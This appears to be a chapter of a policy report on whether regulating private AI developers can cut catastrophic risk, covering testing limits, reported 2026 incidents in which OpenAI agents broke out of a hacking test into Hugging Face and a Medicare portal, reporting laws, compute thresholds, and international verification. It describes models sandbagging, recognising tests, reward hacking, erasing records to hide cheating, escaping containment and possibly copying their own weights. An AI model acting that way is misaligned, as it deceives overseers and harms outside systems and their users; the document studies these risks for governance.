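Even an ideal test cannot easily show that a risk is very small. Suppose testers run a model n times in situations that perfectly represent real use, and it never does anything dangerous. They can be 95% confident only that it misbehaves in fewer than about 3/n of all runs. After 3,000 clean runs, the true rate could still be 1 in 1,000. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about 3 million clean runs, and at that rate a model that performed 100 million tasks a day could still misbehave 100 times a day. Computers can run millions of tests, but nobody knows how to make the tests represent everything the model will encounter in real use.

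Rare failures escaped notice in 2026. Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 of its test runs that summer and found three incidents in which its models had entered other organisations' systems, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. If each incident occurred in a single run, an inspector checking 1,000 runs at random would have had about a 2% chance of finding one.

Barnett and Thiergart are more hopeful about tests for misuse. Testers only have to discover what an attacker could get a model to do, not everything it can do. They can give themselves an advantage by testing a version without safety training, or by training the model on the dangerous task. They can then probably do better than an amateur, so a regulator might get a fairly reliable answer about whether a model would help an amateur build a weapon. They may not do better than a hostile state, and they lose much of their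 advantage if someone steals or publishes the model's weights. Barnett and Thiergart also think it extremely likely that current evaluations miss important kinds of attack.

Predicting what the next model will do is harder still. Developers look for a weaker version of a dangerous ability, hoping it will appear early enough to serve as a warning. If a model can carry out half the steps of a cyberattack, for example, the company might improve its security before training a larger one. But this gives no useful warning if the full ability appears at the same time as the weaker one, or before the next scheduled test. A regulator who licensed training runs would have to rely on such forecasts.

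### Testing for loss of control

Tests for loss of control have an extra problem because a model may recognise a test and behave differently. It might deliberately perform badly, which researchers call sandbagging, and so appear less capable than it is. In *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, Mehta (2026) cites experiments that found sandbagging and awareness of tests in frontier models, and argues that models' abilities have become harder to measure reliably as the models have advanced.

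Extra training can sometimes bring out an ability that a model has held back, but Barnett and Thiergart point out that this works only when people have examples to train it on. Nobody has examples of attacks that no human has thought of. Testers can also give a model an apparent opportunity to do harm unobserved. If the model takes it, they have found a problem, but a model that doesn't may be safe or may have recognised the test.

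Models have also cheated on tests. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, found that they "routinely attempted to cheat on our hardest evaluation tasks". OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to find the answers to their hacking test. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI adds that its models sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs or records to hide their cheating. The company calls the underlying problem reward hacking, which means earning a good score without doing the task as intended. It has worked on the problem for about a decade and still finds it in every current frontier language model. Developers therefore could not yet comply with a law that required models never to cheat.

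Engineers can make such behaviour much rarer. After the break-in, OpenAI measured how often its models attacked the surrounding computers during the same hacking test. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions, though this is OpenAI's own figure and comes from a single test. A rule that reduced all the risk it covered by a factor of 100 would have an effectiveness of 0.99, well short of the 0.9999 needed to bring a 1% annual risk down to one in a million.

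A regulator who tests only the public version of a model learns little about how the model behaves inside the company, where staff may have switched off the safeguards.

### What developers know and governments don't

Developers hold the models, the records of what the models have done and much of the expertise needed to interpret them. Governments therefore face what Singer, Ziosi and colleagues call an evidence dilemma. Acting before they understand the risk may entrench bad rules, but waiting may leave the public unprotected.

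Outside testers often get less access than a company's own staff. Mehta proposes a score for how thoroughly people have tested a model, which takes this into account:

score = Σ (hours × independence × access)

The score adds up each group's testing hours, multiplied by a weight for the group's independence from the developer and another for how much of the model it can examine. Mehta suggests an access weight of 1 for testers who can inspect the model's weights, 0.7 for those who can retrain it, and 0.2 for those who can only send it questions. Fully independent testers who spend 1,000 hours sending questions would add 200 to the score. The company's own staff would add 500 by spending 1,000 hours with full access, if a regulator gave them an independence weight of 0.5. The less independent testing counts for more in this example, so a developer that wants credit for outside tests has a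 reason to give outside testers more access. But the access weights are placeholders, and the score measures effort. Mehta notes that a highly tested model is not always safer.

Governments know least about models that companies use only internally. Stix and colleagues argue that competition will encourage companies to keep their best models to themselves. A model that can do AI research helps its owner build a better one, which moves the leading company further ahead. That company may prefer not to sell its rivals access to such a model, and some models might never be released.

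Stix and colleagues worry mainly that a company will unknowingly build later models, or even do safety research on them, using a model that secretly pursues its own goals. The company could lose control without offering a product for a regulator to approve. Stix and colleagues want companies to test models for hidden goals before using them internally, share the results with selected government agencies, and limit which employees can use the models. California's legislature considered making companies publish their risk assessments of internal use. Instead, the state will receive confidential summaries, and the public won't see the assessments. An analysis by the California State Assembly lists this among several changes that narrowed the bill, SB 53.

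### Two break-ins and who noticed them

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and an Australian government website that publishes statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme.

| | Hugging Face | Medicare statistics portal |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in | 11–13 July | 19 June, Australian time |
| Who first noticed it | Hugging Face | OpenAI, in a later review of old runs |
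| When OpenAI understood its agents' role | 20 July | By 12 August |
| When OpenAI told the victim | 20 July | 10 September |
| When a government was told | The European Commission, before OpenAI's announcement on 21 July | 10 September, by email to a public inbox |
| When the public learned of it | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI | Late September |

OpenAI had several warnings before the Hugging Face break-in. In May an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to a hacking test but advised no need to stop it. On 5 July, after a second alert, they found that agents had taken control of part of the research network. They shut that part down and made repairs, but the leaders of incident response didn't realise how significant the agents'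 messages were. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again the next day.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026) and disclosed it without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI then contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer, and made the connection only after another internal alert on 19 July. OpenAI concedes in its report that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

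In the Medicare case, nobody noticed the breach for almost eight weeks. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on emails released by the Australian parliament, reports that an agent researching medical spending broke into the portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI found the incident while reviewing billions of old test and training runs. It waited another four weeks before emailing Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for tips from the public.

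The agency read the email the next day and took the portal offline on 15 September. Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the break-in on 19 September, exactly three months after it happened. Neither the agency nor the institute had discovered it on its own. At a parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

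Neither break-in was a catastrophe, and OpenAI found no evidence that its agent had seen patients' records. The agents were also easier to investigate than a more careful system that concealed its reasoning might be. OpenAI reports that its models were highly explicit about their attempts at deception in their chains of thought, the written reasoning they produce while working. Staff had to search the company's records to find this evidence.

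### Did OpenAI have to report them?

At a hearing on 10 August, an official from California's Office of Emergency Services testified that the Hugging Face break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report under the state's SB 53, according to Mission Local. Similar laws in New York and Illinois had not yet taken effect.

Arnold and Llerena had already concluded that state law arguably did not require a report. They object to the condition that a model's deception must be reported only if it also shows a greater risk of catastrophe, because often nobody can tell whether it does without the information a report is supposed to provide. They propose that companies report any unexpected event that reveals advanced abilities or a security failure, even if it hurt nobody.

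Reporting duties are less clear in Europe. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the AI Act did require a report on the Hugging Face incident but might not require one for future incidents. Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had both told them about their incidents before making them public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. It is unclear whether this satisfied the law. A Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on the separate RubyGems incident, although Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* notes that the Act is unclear about how severe an incident must be before it has to be reported.

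By October the EU's AI Office was investigating both companies. Hardwareluxx, citing Euronews, reports that the Commission found their voluntary answers inadequate and demanded more details. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act applies, because it exempts most testing before a model goes on sale. One Commission official thinks it can apply when a model escapes from a test and affects the European market. The Commission had not found any breach of the Act at that point.

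Australia had no specific reporting rule for AI incidents when the Medicare break-in occurred. On 18 September, officials briefed the minister responsible for Services Australia that the incident had no regulatory implications. The government is now considering a reporting rule and examining whether the break-in violated existing law.

Governments therefore relied heavily on what OpenAI chose to tell them. OpenAI did inform them, and a spokesperson said it had also contacted law enforcement about Hugging Face, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. But KQED points out that other developers may have had similar incidents without disclosing them. Mehta notes that neither the Bureau of Industry and Security nor CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, has a mandate to make companies report AI incidents.

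### The speed of rule-making

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in 2025, but the law does not take effect until January 2027. Between those dates, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.6, and prepared GPT-6.1 Astra for a release that it later shelved. In September 2026, the legislators who wrote the California, New York and Illinois laws asked companies to agree among themselves on a safe pace, because AI was "likely to exceed the current speed of government action" (KTVU, *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact*, 2026).

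A legislature can save time by leaving the details to an agency. Arnold and Llerena want agencies to have limited powers to change which incidents companies must report, since some kinds will become familiar and new ones will appear. Mehta proposes that the reporting form be reviewed at least once a year, with a faster procedure for emergencies. The same proposal would tighten controls as soon as a model crossed a danger threshold that officials had set in advance. This would remove much of the legislative delay, but officials would still need a reliable test for whether a model had crossed the threshold.

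Companies can help by asking for clearer rules. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI now wants SB 53 to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing. Developers already know how to do this, and an auditor could check whether they are doing it. Kwon told the Australian inquiry that OpenAI now monitors its models in real time during tests. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that this monitoring allowed the company to warn New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours. OpenAI had taken 12 weeks to warn Services Australia.

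### Auditors and inspectors

An independent auditor can find things that a company has missed or would prefer not to publish, but only if the company or the law lets the auditor look. OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to study the Hugging Face incident, and they wrote a 91-page analysis of how the agents had worked together. But Mission Local reports that they agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had responded.

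OpenAI also limited the period they could study. It was 7 to 13 July according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), and 26 June to 13 July according to Mission Local. Both periods leave out the warning in May and the week in which OpenAI worked out what had happened. An auditor with legal powers, of the kind Illinois will require from 2028, could insist on seeing more.

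Auditors find it much easier to verify that a company followed its procedure than that its model is safe. Suppose a company's policy requires 500 tests for help with biological weapons and a manager's signature. An auditor can count the tests and find the signature in a day. To conclude that the model is safe, the auditor would also have to know that the tests covered what an attacker would try, that the testers got the best possible performance from the model, and that the model behaved during testing as it would in real use. The auditor can't learn any of this from the company's paperwork. Checking procedures is still worthwhile, because many accidents involve carelessness. An auditor at OpenAI on 7 July could have asked why hacking tests were resuming two days after staff had discovered that agents controlled part of the network.

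That would have required the auditor to be there at the time. Embedded evaluators are outside specialists who work inside a company and follow its models through training and internal use. Resident inspectors, like those at American nuclear power plants, do a similar job for the government and could have legal powers to demand records or stop a test. Either could have challenged the 27 June decision to let the test continue. Both would also see models the company never releases, so they are the most direct remedy for the information gap.

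But inspectors could not read everything. The week before the Australian hearing, OpenAI said it was reviewing about 50 petabytes of data for possible incidents, using around 7,000 chips at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. At that rate, a full year would cost over $180 million. A handful of inspectors would have to search the records with AI tools, probably the company's own, and might miss whatever those tools missed. Inspectors who spend years in one company could also come to share its view of the risks.

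### Whistleblowers and safety cases

Employees can tell a regulator about dangers their company is hiding. The EU's AI Office lets people who work with developers report concerns and answer follow-up questions anonymously, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). California's SB 53 protects some employees, but the Assembly's analysis shows that legislators removed contractors from its protections. Reporting works only when someone inside knows about the danger. A member of the team that saw unauthorised internet access in May could have reported it, but apparently no one at OpenAI noticed the Medicare break-in until August.

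A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe. A regulator that required one would approve a model only after its developer had shown that it was safe. In an earlier paper, *Declare and Justify* (2024), Barnett and Thiergart propose that regulators make developers state and defend every assumption behind such a case. A developer that relied on capability tests would have to explain, for example, why it believes its testers considered all the important threats and why a warning sign would appear before a dangerous ability. If it could not justify its assumptions, or if the tests revealed an unacceptable danger, it would have to stop development.

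This would expose weak evidence without strengthening it. Barnett and Thiergart think that nobody has even a theoretical method for measuring whether an advanced model would misbehave in new situations. If they are right, a strict regulator would have to halt the most advanced models until researchers found one. A more lenient regulator could approve them on the best arguments available, but approval would then mean only that officials found the case reasonable, not that they knew the risk was negligible.

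A developer could try to avoid the problem by arguing that its model is safe because it can't escape a secure environment. Inspectors can test computer security more directly than a model's goals. But OpenAI was relying on containment when its agents reached Hugging Face. In its report, the company now recommends several independent layers of security, so that a single flaw would not let a model escape. An inspector could check that those layers exist and try to break through them, though a more capable model might find a way through that the inspector missed.

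## Which risks escape rules on private developers?

The fifth premise of the dependence argument is that only private developers pose the danger. But even if every regulated company obeyed every rule, and this removed all the risk those companies create, danger could still come from armed forces, developers in other countries, anyone who had downloaded or stolen a model, and companies too small for the rules to cover.

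### Military and intelligence systems

AI laws generally do not cover national security. The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes, and American states have no authority over federal agencies. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI also excludes national defence and lets governments exempt work that protects national security. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) identifies the convention as the first legally binding treaty on the risks of AI.

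A military AI system could cause a catastrophe by starting a war or making one worse. Armed forces want AI partly because it speeds up decisions, and an officer with a few minutes to respond to an apparent attack may simply approve what the system recommends. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, says in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that China's army has sought to use AI to act faster than its adversaries, and that commanders could come to rely on machines unless clear limits reserve certain decisions for people. He also says there are still too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could trigger a war, which makes this risk hard to estimate.

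A government laboratory could lose control of a model just as a company could, and outsiders would be less likely to find out. Hugging Face was free to publish what it knew about the July break-in, but an intelligence agency could classify a similar incident caused by its own AI agents.

Nobody outside government knows how much frontier work happens in secret. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) argues that a classified track of AI development is permanently separating from the commercial one, with different data and rules. Its evidence includes the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic, which suggests that the government wants control over the models it uses but doesn't show that it can build frontier models itself. Barnett points out that few researchers can meaningfully advance the frontier, so a government would struggle to recruit them in secret. Claude, the best-known model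 on the Pentagon's classified networks, came from a private company. Rules on how private developers train models would therefore affect some military models, but not what armed forces did with them after delivery.

### Developers in other countries

American and European rules apply to a foreign developer only if it does business in those places, but a dangerous model built anywhere could harm people everywhere. China matters most because it has the strongest AI industry outside the United States. Belfield notes that China also regulates generative AI and that its draft AI law used a compute threshold. But no other government can enforce China's rules, so the United States relies mainly on restricting China's supply of chips.

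The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, according to Barnett, so 140,000 would be enough for at least one training run if a single organisation had them all. Smugglers sell to many buyers, so it is less likely that one organisation has them all.

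Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that on 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department announced a rule requiring licences for shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. The rule, in force since 19 November, exempts companies headquartered in the United States, so its effect will depend partly on which customers those companies accept.

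These controls will weaken if China learns to make equally good chips. Defending his government's policy, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips while China built its own chip industry, which he thought was "probably many years behind" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks the United States leads in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

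### Open-weight and stolen models

A developer that publishes a model's weights loses control of the model. Users can retrain it to remove its safeguards, run it without anyone watching, and pass it on. The main danger is misuse, for example by a group that wants help making a biological weapon and would be refused by a company's own service.

Open-weight models are close behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in 2024 that they trailed by 5 to 22 months, depending on the test. In 2025 it put the average lag at about three months. The gap may have changed since, and test scores can overstate the ability of a model trained with the tests in mind. Anthropic's own comparison during the Fable 5 dispute also suggests a small gap, since the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could reproduce the demonstration that had alarmed officials.

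If open-weight models trail closed models by three months to a year, safeguards on closed models only delay misuse. Suppose a closed model becomes able to guide an amateur through making a weapon in January, and its developer blocks every such request. An open-weight model with the same ability might be available by April, or by the following January. Governments could use the delay to stockpile vaccines or tighten controls on laboratory supplies. A US ban on publishing weights would extend the delay only if foreign developers also stopped publishing them, and Grogan notes that most of the leading open-weight reasoning models in early 2026 came from China.

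Theft has the same result without the developer's consent. Barnett puts the weights of the largest open-weight models at about one terabyte, which would take a little over two hours to copy over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. Developers also make many copies of the weights during ordinary training. A company could obey every security rule and still lose its model to a foreign intelligence service, because even the best commercial security may not stop a state.

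A model might also copy itself. Barnett considers systems that could obtain computing power, move their own weights to new servers and adapt to attempts to shut them down. Some could spread widely while being far too weak to cause a catastrophe. He cites a RAND report on extreme countermeasures against a dangerous one, including shutting down the internet and using electromagnetic pulses to disable electronics on the ground. Even those might fail, because some data centres are shielded against such pulses.

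### Small developers and falling compute thresholds

The strictest American rules apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. A small company below that line could train a dangerous model without a safety team and without telling anyone. This is unlikely while dangerous abilities require an enormous amount of computation, but that amount keeps falling as researchers find more efficient methods.

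Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. An ability that needs C operations today will need C ÷ gᵗ after t years if efficiency improves by a factor of g each year. The table starts from an ability that needs 10²⁶ operations today. It assumes that each Nvidia H100 chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, and ignores limits on memory.

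| Yearly efficiency gain | Operations needed after three years | Chips needed for a 100-day training run | Time until the ability needs less than the EU's 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁶ | About 29,000 | Never |
| Threefold | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | About 1,070 | 2.1 years |
| Sixfold | 4.6 × 10²³ | About 134 | 1.3 years |
| Sixtyfold | 4.6 × 10²⁰ | One, for about two weeks | 7 months |

At threefold, a well-funded start-up could train the model after three years, and at sixfold, a university department could. At sixtyfold, the model would need fewer than the 2 × 10²¹ operations that Belfield estimates OpenAI used for GPT-2 in 2019.

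The estimates differ so widely because researchers measure different things. In 2024 Ho and colleagues found that the computation language models need to predict text with a given accuracy had halved about every eight months, a gain of slightly less than threefold each year. The sixtyfold figure comes from Aaron Scher, a colleague of Barnett's, who compared the computation behind models that reached similar scores on tests of ability. His measure includes gains from better data, extra training after the main run, and distillation, in which developers train a small model on a larger model's answers. It may also overstate progress if a small model matches an older one's scores but not its other abilities.

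Scher's broader measure is more relevant to a regulator worried about imitators, because a small developer can use all these shortcuts. But distillation works only after someone has built the larger model. The sixtyfold figure is therefore a better measure of how easily others can copy an ability than of how easily anyone could reach it first. Such a rapid gain also might not continue for three years.

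Regulators can lower the threshold as methods improve, but each reduction extends the rules to more developers, most of them harmless. Barnett thinks regulation based on computation would probably become infeasible if a single consumer chip were enough to train a dangerous model.

Developers could also get around a threshold by spreading one training run across many small data centres. Governments could respond by limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, or by asking internet providers to look for the large data transfers that such training produces. Barnett thinks a competent developer might be able to hide those transfers.

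Thresholds can also miss what happens after the main training run. Grogan reports that OpenAI used less computation to pre-train GPT-5 than it used for GPT-4.5, and relied more on later training. California's law counts later training towards its threshold, but not the computation a model uses once it is running. Reasoning models can solve harder problems when they run for longer.

### How governments could lose the ability to restrain AI

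Barnett's paper, *The Closing Window*, examines whether governments could still stop AI development if they decided they had to. It assumes a regime that Scher and colleagues proposed in 2025. Countries would ban training above a compute threshold and move all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres. They would track new chips from the factory, check that nobody used them for forbidden training, and restrict research that would make the threshold less effective. Other countries would verify all this.

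The paper describes 15 ways for governments to lose this option, in four groups, and judges how hard each would be to reverse.

| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | None | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new chip production | Tampering with chip monitoring |
| Training thresholds | More efficient algorithms; new AI methods or longer running times | Training spread across many sites; failure of limits on research | None |
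| Dangerous models | Building one; releasing one; releasing one that can operate on its own | None | None |
| Politics | None | Dependence on AI; changes in the balance of power | Company influence; refusal of inspections; weak enforcement |

These problems can make one another worse. If algorithms become more efficient, governments have to monitor smaller clusters, so inspections become more intrusive and countries have more reason to refuse them.

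Barnett treats training as much easier to control than use, because a trained model runs on few chips and nobody can verify its deletion. Once a dangerous model existed, governments would have to find and monitor even small clusters. They would need either to detect forbidden work, such as weapons design, or to confirm that every chip ran only approved models. A model that could do AI research might also discover better algorithms without a new training run for inspectors to detect. Barnett acknowledges that the sharp distinction between training and use depends on current methods and could blur.

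Barnett and Scher (2025) write in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that the default course of AI development is likely to end in catastrophe. They want governments to build an "Off Switch" and eventually use it to halt frontier AI development worldwide, possibly for decades. They concede that this plan would be hard to implement, would delay the benefits of AI and is not a complete strategy. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that favours such a halt.

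Someone who thinks a halt would be a mistake could still accept most of *The Closing Window*, because it concerns whether governments could stop AI, not whether they should. But it defines dangerous models very broadly, including any model that could substantially help to build a dangerous one or could be modified to do so. A critic might say this covers much of ordinary AI research. The regime would also be intrusive, since one suggested way to enforce limits on research is to interview researchers regularly about their work. The ratings in the table are Barnett's judgements and have no probabilities attached.

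Some Chinese experts would restrict AI developers much less. At a forum in Hong Kong, they rejected the calls for a slowdown made on 30 November 2026 by the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, according to a Turkish news report, DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*. Gao Wen, who sits on China's national AI advisory committee, wanted limits only on systems that might exceed their design or change their own goals. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, suggested safety standards and compulsory incident reports like those in aviation. These proposals would cost less than a halt. But Gao's would require a regulator to recognise systems that might change their goals, which current tests cannot do reliably.

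### What an international agreement would have to verify

An international agreement could extend the rules to foreign companies and some government projects. To trust it, each country would need to know how many advanced chips the others had, where new ones went, and whether anyone was using them for forbidden training. Barnett suggests starting with satellite images, electricity use and sales records, which don't require access to secret sites. Future chips could report their location. If countries didn't trust the monitoring, they could switch their chips off and let inspectors from rival states confirm it, but then they couldn't use existing models either.

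Arms control is a somewhat encouraging precedent. Under the START treaties, the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of each other's nuclear sites despite deep mistrust. Belfield also points to the rigorous inspections of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is a worse precedent. It had no inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after signing it.

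Inspectors can find and count large data centres, as they can missiles, but model weights and research ideas are easy to hide and copy. An agreement could therefore do a lot to control new training runs but very little about a dangerous model that had already spread. Military data centres would be the hardest to inspect. Barnett warns that governments expecting a ban might stockpile chips to continue in secret.

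Belfield suggests building an international agency gradually. The government institutes that already test frontier models would first work together, then agree on common safeguards, and finally monitor compliance and inspect data centres. He also suggests that the United States and its allies train frontier models in one joint project at highly secure sites, and seek agreements with adversaries only at the end. That would put more of the frontier under a single set of rules but leave China outside for years. Belfield expects such institutions to take years or decades to build. If training became six times more efficient each year, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 1.3 × 10²² after five years, or roughly four H100 chips running for 100 days.

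Druzin and colleagues argue that governments already have a legal duty to act. They rely on the right to life in human rights law and on the precautionary principle, which holds that uncertainty about a serious and irreversible harm is no reason to delay preventing it. They accept that lawyers still debate the principle's exact meaning. Even if a court agreed with them, a general duty to regulate would not give any country the right to inspect another's data centres.

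### The talks between the United States and China

The United States and China, the two governments whose agreement matters most, have started talking. In September 2026 they set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Scott Bessent said the two sides wanted to agree on the main dangers, including "uncontrollable agents" and non-state groups (*US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*). In November he said they also expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release (HeadTopics, *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks*, 2026). They scheduled the next round for 27 November, according to the Taiwanese news report *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (聯合新聞網).

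Few details of the incident channel were public by mid-November. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that neither government had said who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each country would first need a domestic system requiring its major companies to report serious incidents. The United States has no such federal system, and a government can't use the channel to share an incident it doesn't know about. When an OpenAI agent broke into the Australian Medicare portal, OpenAI took almost three months to tell the Australian government.

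The leaders also discussed military AI. After Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent announced that both had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. No written statement from the meeting included this, according to VOA. The Chinese account mentioned keeping AI under human control but no limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news report. The report adds that Joe Biden and Xi had agreed in 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, so the new understanding is broader. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

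None of this yet restricts what either country may build. McGuire thought the September results might already be close to the most the relationship could support. Trump told the Shenzhen summit that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", and his government had announced tighter chip controls three days before he met Xi. The talks could still keep either side from mistaking an accident for an attack. The START treaties also followed years of more modest contacts.

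### Would rules on a few companies cover most of the danger?

A defender of the dependence argument can reply that most of these actors cannot yet cause a catastrophe. The most capable models still come from a few companies in two countries, and Barnett agrees that most AI chips are in American data centres. Governments also buy frontier models from private companies, and small developers learn from models that larger ones have released. If a new danger appears first at a large American company, American regulators have the first chance to stop it.

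This reply is more convincing for loss of control than for misuse. The first system able to escape its developers' control and cause a catastrophe will probably be among the most capable in the world, so it will probably belong to a frontier developer. If strict rules made that developer find and fix the problem, others might learn from the solution. But the rules would have to cover internal deployment, and Chinese developers would have to follow similar ones.

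Who builds a dangerous model first matters much less for misuse, because an attacker can wait for an open-weight version. The danger then lasts as long as people keep copies. Rules on leading companies would cover most of the misuse risk for the first few months and a falling share after that, unless better defences made the model's abilities less harmful.

Even if rules on American frontier developers covered most of the risk in the near term, a substantial risk would remain. For illustration, if the total risk were 1% a year and the rules covered 90% of it and eliminated that part entirely, the remaining risk would be 0.1% a year, a thousand times the one-in-a-million threshold. Reducing it further would require agreements with other governments or defences that work no matter who owns the model.

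## What does the regulation of other dangerous technologies show?

Both sides of the debate argue from earlier technologies. People who expect regulation to prevent an AI catastrophe can point to airliners, which governments regulate closely and which rarely crash. Their critics can point to the Fukushima nuclear accident or to spam. The strength of each comparison depends on whether regulation failed to reduce the harm or reduced it without eliminating it.

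### Civil aviation

Aviation is the best case for regulation. Commercial jets had more than 35 fatal accidents per million departures in 1959 and fewer than five in 1969, according to Boeing figures cited in Werfelman's *80 Years of Aviation Safety*, an article for the Flight Safety Foundation. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counts one fatal accident for every 5.6 million flights from 2021 to 2025, or about 0.18 per million. IATA includes propeller-driven airliners and Boeing does not, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that the rate has fallen about 200-fold since 1959.

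Regulation has not eliminated deaths in air accidents, but there are far fewer per flight than there were. In 2025, eight fatal accidents among 38.7 million flights killed 394 people on board. A 200-fold reduction removes 99.5% of a risk, but cutting a 1% annual risk of AI catastrophe to one in a million would take a 10,000-fold reduction.

Aviation regulators begin with certification, a form of licensing. An airliner cannot carry passengers until a regulator has approved its design, and airlines and pilots need approval too. If a fault appears later, the regulator can order repairs or ground every aircraft of that type.

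After a plane crash, official investigators look for the cause to help prevent more crashes. In 1954 two Comets, the first jet airliners, broke up in flight. British investigators put a Comet's fuselage in a water tank and raised and lowered the pressure inside to imitate repeated flights. After the equivalent of about 3,000 flights, the metal cracked. Engineers then knew how the aircraft had failed and could design and test later cabins with that in mind.

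Investigators can also learn from accidents that kill nobody. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) lists 306 accidents from 2016 to 2025, of which 31 were fatal. Near misses provide still more information, if people share it. In 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA. In 1976 NASA began running a confidential system through which any American pilot could report such mistakes.

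Regulation is only one reason flying has become safer. Airbus' *Fatal Accidents* calls the new technology in each generation of aircraft a key reason for the improvement. Airlines and private bodies have also contributed. For example, Werfelman credits the Flight Safety Foundation with the first international confidential reporting system.

Comparisons between airlines suggest that oversight matters as well. In 2025, airlines on the register of IATA's safety audit had 0.98 accidents per million flights, compared with 2.55 for other airlines. Most airlines buy aircraft from the same few manufacturers, so technology alone probably doesn't explain the difference. But the audit is run by an industry body, not a government, and airlines that were already careful may be more likely to join it.

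Even the aviation industry does not always learn from its accidents. IATA found that governments had properly completed only 63% of the investigation reports due on accidents from 2019 to 2023. In Africa, which has the highest accident rate of any region, the figure was 19%.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

A regulator with full power to stop an aircraft can still approve a dangerous one. Two Boeing 737 MAXs crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. Those deaths are almost a third of the 1,115 that Boeing counts on board commercial jets from 2016 to 2025. Boeing excludes the Air India crash of June 2025, which killed 241 people on board, because its cause was still undetermined.

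The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to push its nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was climbing too steeply. MCAS relied on only one of the aircraft's two sensors at a time. In both crashes that sensor gave a false reading, and MCAS repeatedly forced the nose down until the pilots lost control.

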